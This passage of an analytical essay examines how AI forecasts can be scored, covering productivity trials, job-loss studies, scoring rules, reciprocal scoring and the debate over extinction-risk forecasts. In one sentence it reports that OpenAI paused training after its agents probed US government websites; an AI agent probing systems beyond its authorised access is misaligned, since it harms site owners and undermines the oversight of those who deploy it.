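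The 5% is a bigger problem, because a trial of programmers can't measure how much of the economy's work AI will take on. If that share were 50%, an 18% saving would give a gain of 9%. Modest and dramatic forecasts differ mostly in this share, and more trials of the same tasks won't narrow the difference.

Effects can also shrink or grow when everyone has the technology. Suppose 200 freelance designers compete for 100 contracts, and researchers give AI to half of them. The half with AI wins 60 contracts and the other half wins 40, so the trial shows a 50% advantage. If all 200 had AI, there would still be only 100 contracts. The trial correctly measured the advantage AI gives a designer over rivals who lack it, but that advantage came at the rivals' expense.

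Trials can also understate the gains from AI. Many of the economists' comparisons with electricity assume that firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. A trial that gives individuals AI for a few months, in workplaces designed without it, would miss those benefits.

Researchers could include more of the competition and reorganisation in the comparison by assigning AI to whole teams or towns instead of single tasks, but they would have fewer units to compare and a less precise answer. METR has considered a smaller version, in which each programmer uses AI for all tasks or for none. It expects this design to reduce the problem of withheld tasks but lead more people to refuse to take part.

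### A fall with more than one explanation

Outside a trial, forecasters may agree on the outcome and still not know whose forecast was right. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's paper, employment in this group fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Older workers saw little effect.

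Scoring a forecast of job losses requires knowing whether it predicted a relative decline or a fall in the number of jobs. If young people's jobs in exposed occupations fell by 4% while comparable jobs elsewhere grew by 10%, the relative decline would be about 13%. A forecast of a 13% relative decline would then be right, but a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 13% would be badly wrong.

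Neither forecast includes a cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but they weren't strongly linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted generative AI. Other research cited in the same paper found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable and wages in the most exposed sectors hadn't fallen, although employment there had lagged.

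Remote work is one possible alternative explanation. The tasks AI does best are done on a screen, and so are the tasks people can do from home. If beginners learn less when they rarely sit near experienced colleagues, firms with many remote staff may have stopped hiring beginners. Employment would then have fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI even if no firm had used AI.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to study jobs that are exposed to AI or can be done remotely, but not both. If AI is the cause, young people should also be losing exposed jobs that require them to be on site, such as reception work. If remote work is the cause, they should be losing jobs that people do from home but AI can't do well. Each of these groups has fewer jobs, so the estimates will be less certain than the 13%. Timing also helps, because remote work spread in 2020 and generative AI only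 after late 2022. But technology firms also cut back on hiring around 2022, when interest rates rose, which makes it harder to attribute a later decline to AI.

The Danish result doesn't rule out AI as the cause either. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may still put off hiring a trainee because it expects AI to do the trainee's work in two years. Employment would then fall because of AI, with no link to the firm's own use of it. A forecaster who said in 2022 that this gap would open deserves full credit for predicting it. It is still disputed whether a forecaster who said AI would cause the gap deserves credit for that claim.

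### Forecasts that change what they predict

If firms stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to replace them, the forecast has helped to produce the outcome. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. A forecast can also prompt action that makes it less accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists forecast labour force participation of about 59% in 2030 if AI progressed rapidly, and expected a retraining programme to raise it by one percentage point. If Congress responded to that forecast by passing such a programme, and participation came in at 60%, the forecast would be about a point too low.

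Proper scoring rules assume that the report doesn't affect the event. Let f(p) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced p. The expected Brier score is then

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

When the forecaster has no influence on the event, f is constant and honesty gets the best expected score as usual. A forecaster who does have influence can also improve the second term by pushing the event towards certainty.

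If employers read a forecast that many of them will freeze entry-level hiring, the forecast could affect whether they do. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the actual probability of a freeze 0.1 + 0.8p. The only forecast that matches its own consequences is then 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Announcing 100% raises the actual probability to 90% and gives an expected score of 0.10. Announcing 0% lowers it to 10% and does equally well, so the Brier score rewards exaggeration equally in either direction. The log score does little better, because the reports with the best expected log scores are about 96% and 4%.

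Warnings that provoke a response distort the incentive less. Suppose a forecast of mass layoffs leads the government to act, so that announcing a probability p makes the actual probability 0.6 − 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast, which matches the probability it produces, is 40%. But the forecaster gets a slightly better expected Brier score by overstating the risk. The best score comes from announcing 42.5%, which lowers the actual probability to about 39%.

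Most forecasters have much less influence than this. If raising a forecast by ten points moves the true probability by at most one point, the forecast with the best Brier score is never more than about 5.6 points from the resulting probability. One anonymous member of a panel of hundreds has almost no reason to distort a forecast. The head of an AI company has more influence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. If it stays near 5%, he may have been wrong, or he may have helped persuade governments and firms to prevent the rise. To tell which, we would have to know what unemployment would have been if he had said nothing.

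METR's second trial had a related problem. Some programmers kept tasks out of the study when they expected AI to save them the most time on those tasks, so their expectations helped determine which effects METR could measure.

Organisers can keep forecasts secret until the questions resolve, which prevents the forecasts from influencing the outcome but also removes most of their value to governments. They can also ask for a separate forecast for each possible policy response, such as labour force participation with and without a retraining programme. But if a forecast of low participation without the programme persuades Congress to pass it, that forecast can no longer be scored.

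## What can be checked before the outcome arrives?

People who have to act before a forecast resolves can still partly check it. They can score the forecast against the years that have passed without the event, look for contradictions, track how forecasters change their minds, and see how well forecasters predict one another's forecasts.

### Each year without the event

Suppose two forecasters disagree about when machines will be able to do all office work. The fast forecaster's median date is 3 years away and the slow forecaster's is 20 years away. Each thinks that, for as long as the event hasn't happened, its chance of happening stays constant. If the median is m years away, the probability of "not yet" after t years is

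2^(−t/m).

This gives the fast forecaster a 21% chance of arrival in each year and the slow forecaster a 3.4% chance.

The fast forecaster gave a 50% chance that three years would pass without the event, and the slow forecaster gave 90%. Three years have now passed without it, which favours the slow forecaster by 1.8 to 1. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now give the slow forecaster's probabilities a 64% chance of being right. Organisers can keep a running total, because each year without the event adds −0.23 to the fast forecaster's log score and −0.03 to the slow forecaster's. But the odds reach 10 to 1 only after almost 12 such years.

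The milestone's arrival is stronger evidence than three quiet years. If machines reach the milestone exactly three years in, the arrival alone favours the fast forecaster by 6.7 to 1, because that forecaster's chance of arrival at any given moment was 20/3 times the slow forecaster's. The three quiet years favour the slow forecaster by 1.8 to 1, so the combined evidence favours the fast forecaster by 3.7 to 1.

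When a forecaster's median date has just passed without the predicted event, the miss is weak evidence against the forecast, though critics often treat it as a refutation. The forecaster gave a 50% chance that the event would not have happened by then, and no rival can have given more than 100%, so the miss favors a rival by at most 2 to 1. If the forecaster had given a 95% chance that the event would happen by that date, the miss could favor a rival by 20 to 1. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a single headline date, so forecasters need to publish probabilities for several dates.

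Years without AGI provide little evidence about which of two forecasters is more accurate if both expect a long wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median date for AGI, given that it arrives before 2100, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. If we convert each median to a constant yearly chance of AGI, four more years without it would favour the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.02 to 1. A forecaster who says AGI will never arrive gets a perfect score every year until it does.

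### Contradictions

Some forecasts contain errors that anyone can find before the outcome is known. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. These probabilities are inconsistent, because if AGI arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2035. The table compares the total Brier score (lower is better) for these two answers with the total for answering 25% both times.

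| What happens | 30% and 20% | 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| AGI between 2031 and 2035 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| No AGI by 2035 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

Every set of probabilities that breaks the rules of logic has a consistent replacement that scores better whatever happens. A forecaster who gives inconsistent probabilities has therefore certainly lost points, even though nobody knows yet what the score will be.

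In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) excluded 72 of 1,479 participants for giving logically impossible ranges on at least two of ten questions, such as a 75th percentile below the median.

Contradictions are harder to notice in conditional forecasts. Suppose someone gives AI-caused extinction a 1% chance, gives some warning sign a 20% chance, and says that extinction would have a 10% chance if the sign appeared. The chance of both happening is then 2% (20% × 10%), which is more than the 1% given to extinction overall. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, built this check into a survey about AI risk and prompted respondents to revise any answers that failed it.

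The check shows that the three numbers can't all be right, but not which one is wrong. This respondent could raise the total to 2% or lower the 10% to 5%, and those changes would reflect quite different beliefs. Someone can also pass every such test with absurd forecasts, such as a zero chance of AI progress in every year.

### Forecasts that keep moving

A forecaster's probabilities should also be consistent over time. If a forecaster says 40% today but is sure to say 50% next month, they should say 50% now. More generally, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so the expected revision should be zero.

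Revisions don't have to go up and down equally often. The fast forecaster above gives a 50% chance of arrival within three years. After one quiet year, the chance of arrival by the same date falls to 37%, and after two it falls to 21%. At the start, the forecaster sees a 79% chance that the first year will be quiet, which would cut the forecast to 37%, and a 21% chance of arrival that year, which would raise it to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average 50%, the same as the original forecast.

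If a forecaster thinks an event has the same chance of happening each year, their median date moves a year later with every year that passes without it. Someone who has been saying "three years away" for a decade may therefore be consistent. Their forecasts still score poorly over that decade, because they implied only a 10% chance that the event wouldn't happen in those ten years.

Published AI timelines have moved in both directions. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. A year without such machines should by itself push the date slightly later, so either the respondents were reacting to news or the change came from who answered. A large revision is a sign of irrationality only if it reliably predicts another revision in the same direction.

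AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later in February 2026 and earlier again by November. If the directions were random, two revisions would go in opposite directions half the time, so these two are almost no evidence about the forecasters' judgement. Even five revisions in a row in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16.

thezvi's complaint that many people had shortened their timelines too late amounted to saying that their revisions were predictable. A critic who thinks a forecaster is updating too slowly can test this by writing down where the forecaster's median will be in six months, then checking it at that point rather than waiting decades.

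Forecasters can also revise too much. If a forecaster starts at probability p and revises rationally, the squared changes, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should add up on average to p(1 − p). For someone who starts at 40%, that is 0.24. Ten moves between 40% and 60% add up to 0.40, even before the final jump. On one question this might be bad luck, but an average that high over many questions would show that the forecaster overreacts to news.

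Panels provide more revisions to check, but fewer than their size suggests. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, seven superforecasters estimated the probability of AI-caused extinction in mid-2023 and again in 2024. Two raised their estimates about fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five did not change theirs. A rational forecaster's probability has at most a one in four chance of ever rising fourfold, so two such rises among seven forecasters are unremarkable.

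The Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel first repeated a question in 2026, asking again about AI's impact on society by 2040. That gives one revision per person, but testing whether one revision predicts the next requires at least two. Panelists also read the same news, so their revisions may be correlated. If the correlation between any two people's revisions is 0.5, 300 revisions provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

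### Predicting other forecasters

When no outcome will ever arrive, organisers can score forecasters against each other. In the version Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits people with strong track records on questions that have resolved and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Everyone answers the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The organiser then pays each forecaster according to how close their answer is to the other team's median.

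Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest answers. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. But they could also agree on a less accurate one. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if they all agree. If all three say zero, each gets the full prize and none can gain by working harder. If they know that at least one of them always does the work, the others have a reason to do it too. The method therefore relies on the forecasters' reputations.

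Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using information only they have. A forecaster who finds an obscure foreign article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will.

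In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, including vaccinations, share prices and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group when the comparison covered each group's full range of scores.

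This is good evidence that people work about as hard to match a respected panel as to match reality. It is weaker evidence that two panels would work as hard with only each other to match. The superforecasters in this experiment were competing for accuracy, so real outcomes still influenced the forecasts that the matching group was trying to predict.

The COVID-19 policy study had no such link for its main questions. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters predicted US deaths, first as things stood and then if the government immediately introduced each of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues could only compare the ranking with later research, which also found contact tracing and bans on large gatherings to be among the less effective measures. But several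 studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The forecasters were judging a stricter order than most American ones, which may explain some of the difference.

One forecast could be checked directly. The median for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, far below the official count of just under 379,000. Suppose one member had privately expected 379,000 and had correctly guessed that the other team would say 280,000. Reporting 379,000 would have cost that person money.

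The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement on a shared error. If two teams' medians share an error of 100 and each also has a separate error of about 10, the medians will typically differ by about 14 while both miss the truth by about 100. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematical argument by assuming that each forecaster receives independent and unbiased information. That assumption fails for forecasters who read the same epidemiological models or the same reports about AI.

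When forecasters are scored on how closely they match another group's forecast, their best answer to the most disputed questions about AI depends on who is in that group. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group gave this a 20% chance and the sceptics gave it 0.12%. A forecaster would score best by answering 20% if compared with the concerned group and 0.12% if compared with the sceptics, regardless of what the forecaster believed.

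How well forecasters predict the other side's answers can still show who understands its argument. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters to estimate the answers of more worried experts. A sceptic who can't do this accurately has probably not understood the experts' argument. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using predictions of other forecasters' judgements to assess explanations and policies as well as probabilities.

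Bayesian truth serum, an older, related method, dates from a 2004 paper by Dražen Prelec. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how common each answer will be. An answer scores higher if it is more common than respondents predicted, for example if 20% choose it when the typical prediction was 10%. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that this makes people more honest in online surveys, but people can answer honestly and still share the same mistaken belief.

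### What did 23% mean?

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread as questions about the outcome itself. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave its members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say, in December 2030, that each best matched the world. Like a panel vote on whether AGI exists, this gives the organisers a definite result to score forecasts against. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress.

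The first version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to see it even if it doesn't. The expert should then predict an average vote of

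0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

An expert who has the same beliefs about the panel but predicts a vote of 23% must think that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. The best prediction also depends on the scoring rule. Here the penalty was the squared error, which makes the average of 36% the best prediction. If the penalty were proportional to the error, the best prediction would be 20%, the more likely of the two votes.

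Many respondents probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. If most people gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original description might have been right, but we can't tell from the answers whether they did.

The institute corrected the wording in the report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid description. It defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but anyone can count votes. It also said the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. Titotal accepts that the mistake concerned one question out of 18, but recommends asking experts for their own probability as well as their forecast of the vote. That seems better, since organisers can score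 the vote forecast and readers mostly want to know the probability.

### Which early signs are worth watching?

The concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about 2100. Neither group changed its view much during the project, but a good early question could at least help them identify what to argue about.

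McCaslin and colleagues developed a systematic way to find such questions, called conditional trees. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that estimate a lot. The interviewers usually repeated this for two later dates, each time assuming the earlier events had happened, so the answers formed branches. The team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their extinction forecast.

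A question's value depends on both numbers. Let U be extinction and c the early sign. The value of learning whether c happens is

P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures the move from a probability of p to one of q. The total is the improvement in log score that the forecaster expects from learning the answer.

One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance. This person gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections, housing or similar parts of life by 2030, and said that this would raise the chance of extinction to 10%. It follows that the chance would fall to about 0.05% if the event didn't happen. The value is

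0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.0020.

Learning for certain whether extinction will happen would be worth 0.0079 to this forecaster, and the question gets 25% of that maximum. But there is a 99.5% chance that the answer will be no, which would only halve the very small probability the forecaster gives to extinction.

The table gives the superforecasters' average answers for five questions. The third column shows how many times higher they would put the risk of extinction if the event happened.

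| Event | Chance | Risk multiplied by | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| AI shuts many people out of basic services or rights, by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, to 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% |
| Machines match human intelligence, by 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% |
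| AI makes over $1 million of purchases a year by itself, by 2030 | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% |

The question about human-level machines came from Metaculus, where it was one of the most popular AI questions. It was almost useless to these forecasters because neither answer would change their view of the risk. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms.

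That comparison draws on eight people, and some of its results depend mostly on one of them. The question about AI shutting people out, for example, averaged 3.6% because one forecaster gave it 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Even the best question would leave these forecasters with about 94% of their uncertainty about extinction.

The method also measures only how people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. People may disagree even about whether a given outcome should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. If no AGI that passes tests of both ability and safety exists by 2070, the superforecasters would on average multiply their risk estimate by 0.8 and the experts theirs by 1.5. The superforecasters may be thinking of a world without AGI, and the experts of one with dangerous AGI.

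A reader of *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, raised a similar difficulty. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 than if they didn't. Such an incident would suggest that AI was dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into making it safer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up as the questions resolve, to see whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. A forecaster who said a warning would raise their estimate tenfold, and then explains the warning away, has failed this test regardless of what happens in 2100.

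### When the condition fails

Early signs are useful only if forecasters say in advance what they would conclude from them, so much of this work consists of conditional forecasts. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate after several hypothetical developments, and how that would affect society. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100, pairs the question about extinction with each of four early signs. In each pair, one forecast assumes that the sign appears and the other that it doesn't, so at least one will never get a score.

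Readers can also easily mistake the difference between two such forecasts for the effect of the policy. Suppose a severe epidemic and a mild one are equally likely, and would kill 400,000 and 100,000 people without a mask mandate. A mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either case, and the government has an 80% chance of introducing one if the epidemic is severe and a 20% chance if it is mild. The correct forecasts are 306,000 deaths with a mandate and 160,000 without, even though the mandate saves lives in both cases. Karger and colleagues warn against reading such pairs as causal. They instead asked what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. That is the right question for a government, but the answers can't be checked against any outcome.

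The same problem affects conditional forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, gives forecasts of serious harm under different scenarios for AI progress. The institute claims only that these forecasts partly identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Companies did not always keep to that pace during the year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites.

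AI Futures' forecast is conditional on companies proceeding "as fast as is technically feasible". If no company has an automated coder by the end of 2027, AI Futures could fairly reply that this condition wasn't met. But a pause of a few weeks can't explain a delay of years, and the condition doesn't specify how long a pause has to be before it counts. Companies always give up some speed for safety tests, customers or cost. If the milestone arrives on time despite the pauses, supporters will reasonably count that in the forecast's favour. If they also excuse every late arrival, no arrival date can count against it.

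Scoring the forecast only up to the first long pause, and counting the earlier months as time without the event, would introduce the same kind of bias as cancelling questions when fast progress breaks the measure. The bias arises because companies are more likely to pause when their systems become capable enough to alarm them.

A better remedy is to define the condition precisely and forecast that too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a leading company will pause training for more than a month before the end of 2027. The forecaster gives an automated coder by then a 60% chance without such a pause and a 10% chance with one. The overall chance is

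0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

If a long pause happens, nobody can score the 60%, but organisers can still score the 20%, the 10% and the 50%. A forecaster who had published only the 60% would have no score.

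## Does a good record show whom to trust about events without precedent?

A forecast of catastrophe may resolve too late to be useful, but governments can still look at how accurate the forecaster has been on other questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that forecasts of human extinction caused by AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and that no forecaster's track record can change this.

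Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race, has to give reasons when it restricts what people may do, especially when the burden falls more heavily on some people than on others. A forecaster could supply those reasons by pointing to similar past cases, or by deducing the probability from a theory that people have grounds to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is possible for extinction from AI.

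Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept estimates of the risk of human extinction from an asteroid, which is also unprecedented, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate the computing power that AGI would need from that of the brain, but this requires much shakier assumptions and leaves out the question of control.

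Forecasters must then rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The most worried quarter of experts gave at least 12%, over 100 times the highest figure among the least worried quarter of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written explanations and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

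A good track record doesn't excuse forecasters from explaining their predictions about unprecedented events. Skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting an alien landing, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI about as far from anything that organisers have scored. They also argue that overestimating rare events barely affects a forecaster's score, a mathematical claim that anyone can check.

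### What the defenders answer

Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to events without precedent in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. "Unlikely" could mean either a 5% or a 25% chance of people landing on Mars by 2050, and a space agency might plan differently for each. Alexander also denies that giving a number implies more knowledge than the forecaster has. A fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction both have a 50% chance of landing heads, because a probability describes how likely an outcome is, not how much evidence supports the estimate. His main evidence that such numbers are useful is the record of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, so an oil trader would do better using their estimates than guessing, even though each event happens only once.

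Alexander wrote before Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite his article and largely agree with it. They object to governments using these probabilities of extinction, but not in principle to probabilities for unique events or to companies using such probabilities. They doubt that a record on political and business questions carries over to extinction, so Samotsvety's calibration on those questions doesn't answer their objection.

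Other defenders point out that governments still have to judge how likely nuclear escalation is, though it also has hardly any precedents. The Metaculus crowd gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened, while many commentators were still dismissing the idea. This was a success, but invasions are common in history and troops were visibly gathering at the border, so it is better evidence that crowds can follow news than that they can estimate a risk with no such signs.

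Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but as a reader commented on their essay, it's hard to see how anyone could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible, though they leave the details to later essays. Governments would still have to choose the range. A precaution that costs 0.1% of the loss it prevents is worth taking if the risk is 1% but not if it is 0.01%, so anyone who rejects it has in effect judged the risk to be low.

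Both sides value forecasts of AI milestones, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting past milestones is evidence of skill at predicting future ones. The two sides disagree about whether a good record on milestones is also a reason to trust someone's forecasts about extinction.

### A trillion questions, or a thousand

To show that scores can't expose exaggerated fears, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the true probability. The other does the same, except that they report 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million questions for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and around a trillion for the better Brier score.

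The calculation is worth repeating. Call the floor ε, here 0.01. For an event with a true probability p below the floor, the second forecaster's expected loss in log score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

Averaged over all values of p from 0 to ε, this is about ε/4, or 0.0025. Only one question in 100 concerns an event that unlikely, so the average loss over all questions is 0.000025. The score on any single question, meanwhile, has a variance of about 0.25, because some events are easy to predict and others aren't. Detecting so small a loss between separate sets of questions takes

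1.645² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.000025²,

or about two billion questions for each forecaster. The same method gives about two trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor left constants out of their estimate, so for their own example they were, if anything, too generous to scoring.

Nearly all of that difficulty disappears in a paired comparison. If both forecasters answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99 out of 100, and the difference in their scores on those is exactly zero. On the rest, the difference in log scores has a mean of 0.0025 and a variance that also happens to be about 0.0025. The number of shared questions about events with true chances below 1% is then

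1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025²,

or about 1,080. For the Brier score it is about 810. These figures rely on a bell-curve approximation that is slightly optimistic, because only about five of the 1,080 events would happen and each one matters a lot. The table allows for this.

| Questions answered | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, any probability | 2 billion each | 2 trillion each |
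| Same questions, any probability | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Same questions, all with true chances below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". Larger exaggerations are even easier to expose. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how anyone could choose between a forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at one in a million. If the two had disagreed that much about 300 independent events and none had happened, the record would favour the lower forecasts by 20 to 1. The concerned and sceptical groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20% and 0.12% respectively. If they had disagreed that much about 14 independent events and none had happened, the record would favour the sceptics by 22 to 1.

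But no such set of questions exists for AI, so the objection still holds. Few of the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament resembled a catastrophe. The questions would also have to be almost completely independent. If score differences had a correlation of just 0.001, a million questions would provide less evidence than 1,000 independent ones, by the formula for linked questions. The judges would have to be nearly perfect too, because the events are so rare that a 1% error rate would make the forecaster with the 1% floor appear accurate.

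Someone could be very good at using long records to forecast rare events in other fields, such as plane crashes and bank failures, and still exaggerate the dangers of AI.

Real forecasters also differ on ordinary questions, which makes an overall score a poor guide to their judgement of rare events. An error of one percentage point on every question worsens the average Brier score by 0.0001, and the 1% floor worsens it by about a three-hundredth of that. A forecaster who overstates every remote danger but is slightly more accurate about everything else will therefore get the better overall score, however many questions they answer. Narayanan and Kapoor had this situation in mind, and they are right about it. Scoring the low-probability questions separately solves the problem, if there are enough of them.

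Forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in a disaster, have a further problem that more data can't fully solve. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that two forecasts can differ by any amount in how they treat the most extreme outcomes and still have almost the same expected score under a proper scoring rule. For example, a second forecast could match the first except for a one-in-a-million chance that deaths follow a much more extreme distribution. It would still give every outcome at least 99.9999% of the probability the first does, so its log score could never be worse by more than about a millionth. Yet it may give a large enough disaster a probability thousands of times higher. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) considers using several scoring rules at once as a way around the result, but still questions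 whether proper scores are suited to judging extremes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes forecasts upwards. The log score's penalty for a confident error has no limit, so they infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. A footnote in their essay more accurately recommends the average. A forecaster who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible should report 0.505%. That is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one, but it isn't an exaggeration, because if the forecaster's beliefs are right, such events will happen 0.505% of the time.

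Their suspicion about who makes the forecasts is more plausible. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. If forecasters always favoured the incumbent, a few election results would expose the bias, but there are no comparable results to expose a shared bias about extinction.

### Grading only the disasters

The public tends to check forecasts after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the scientists' acquittal in 2015. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use the case to introduce a general problem with grading forecasts only when disaster strikes, which is that the best strategy is then to predict disaster every time.

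They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that was pure chance. The ideal forecaster knew the first part and correctly stated the uncertainty in the rest. The second forecaster ignored the knowable part and always gave the long-run distribution. The extremist knew as much as the ideal forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. The table gives their average CRPS, where lower is better.

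| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist does best on the extreme outcomes despite being by far the worst forecaster overall. Those outcomes average about 2.1, mostly because of luck that nobody could have foreseen. The ideal forecaster's central estimate for them averages 0.7, or 1.4 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.2, only 1.1 too high.

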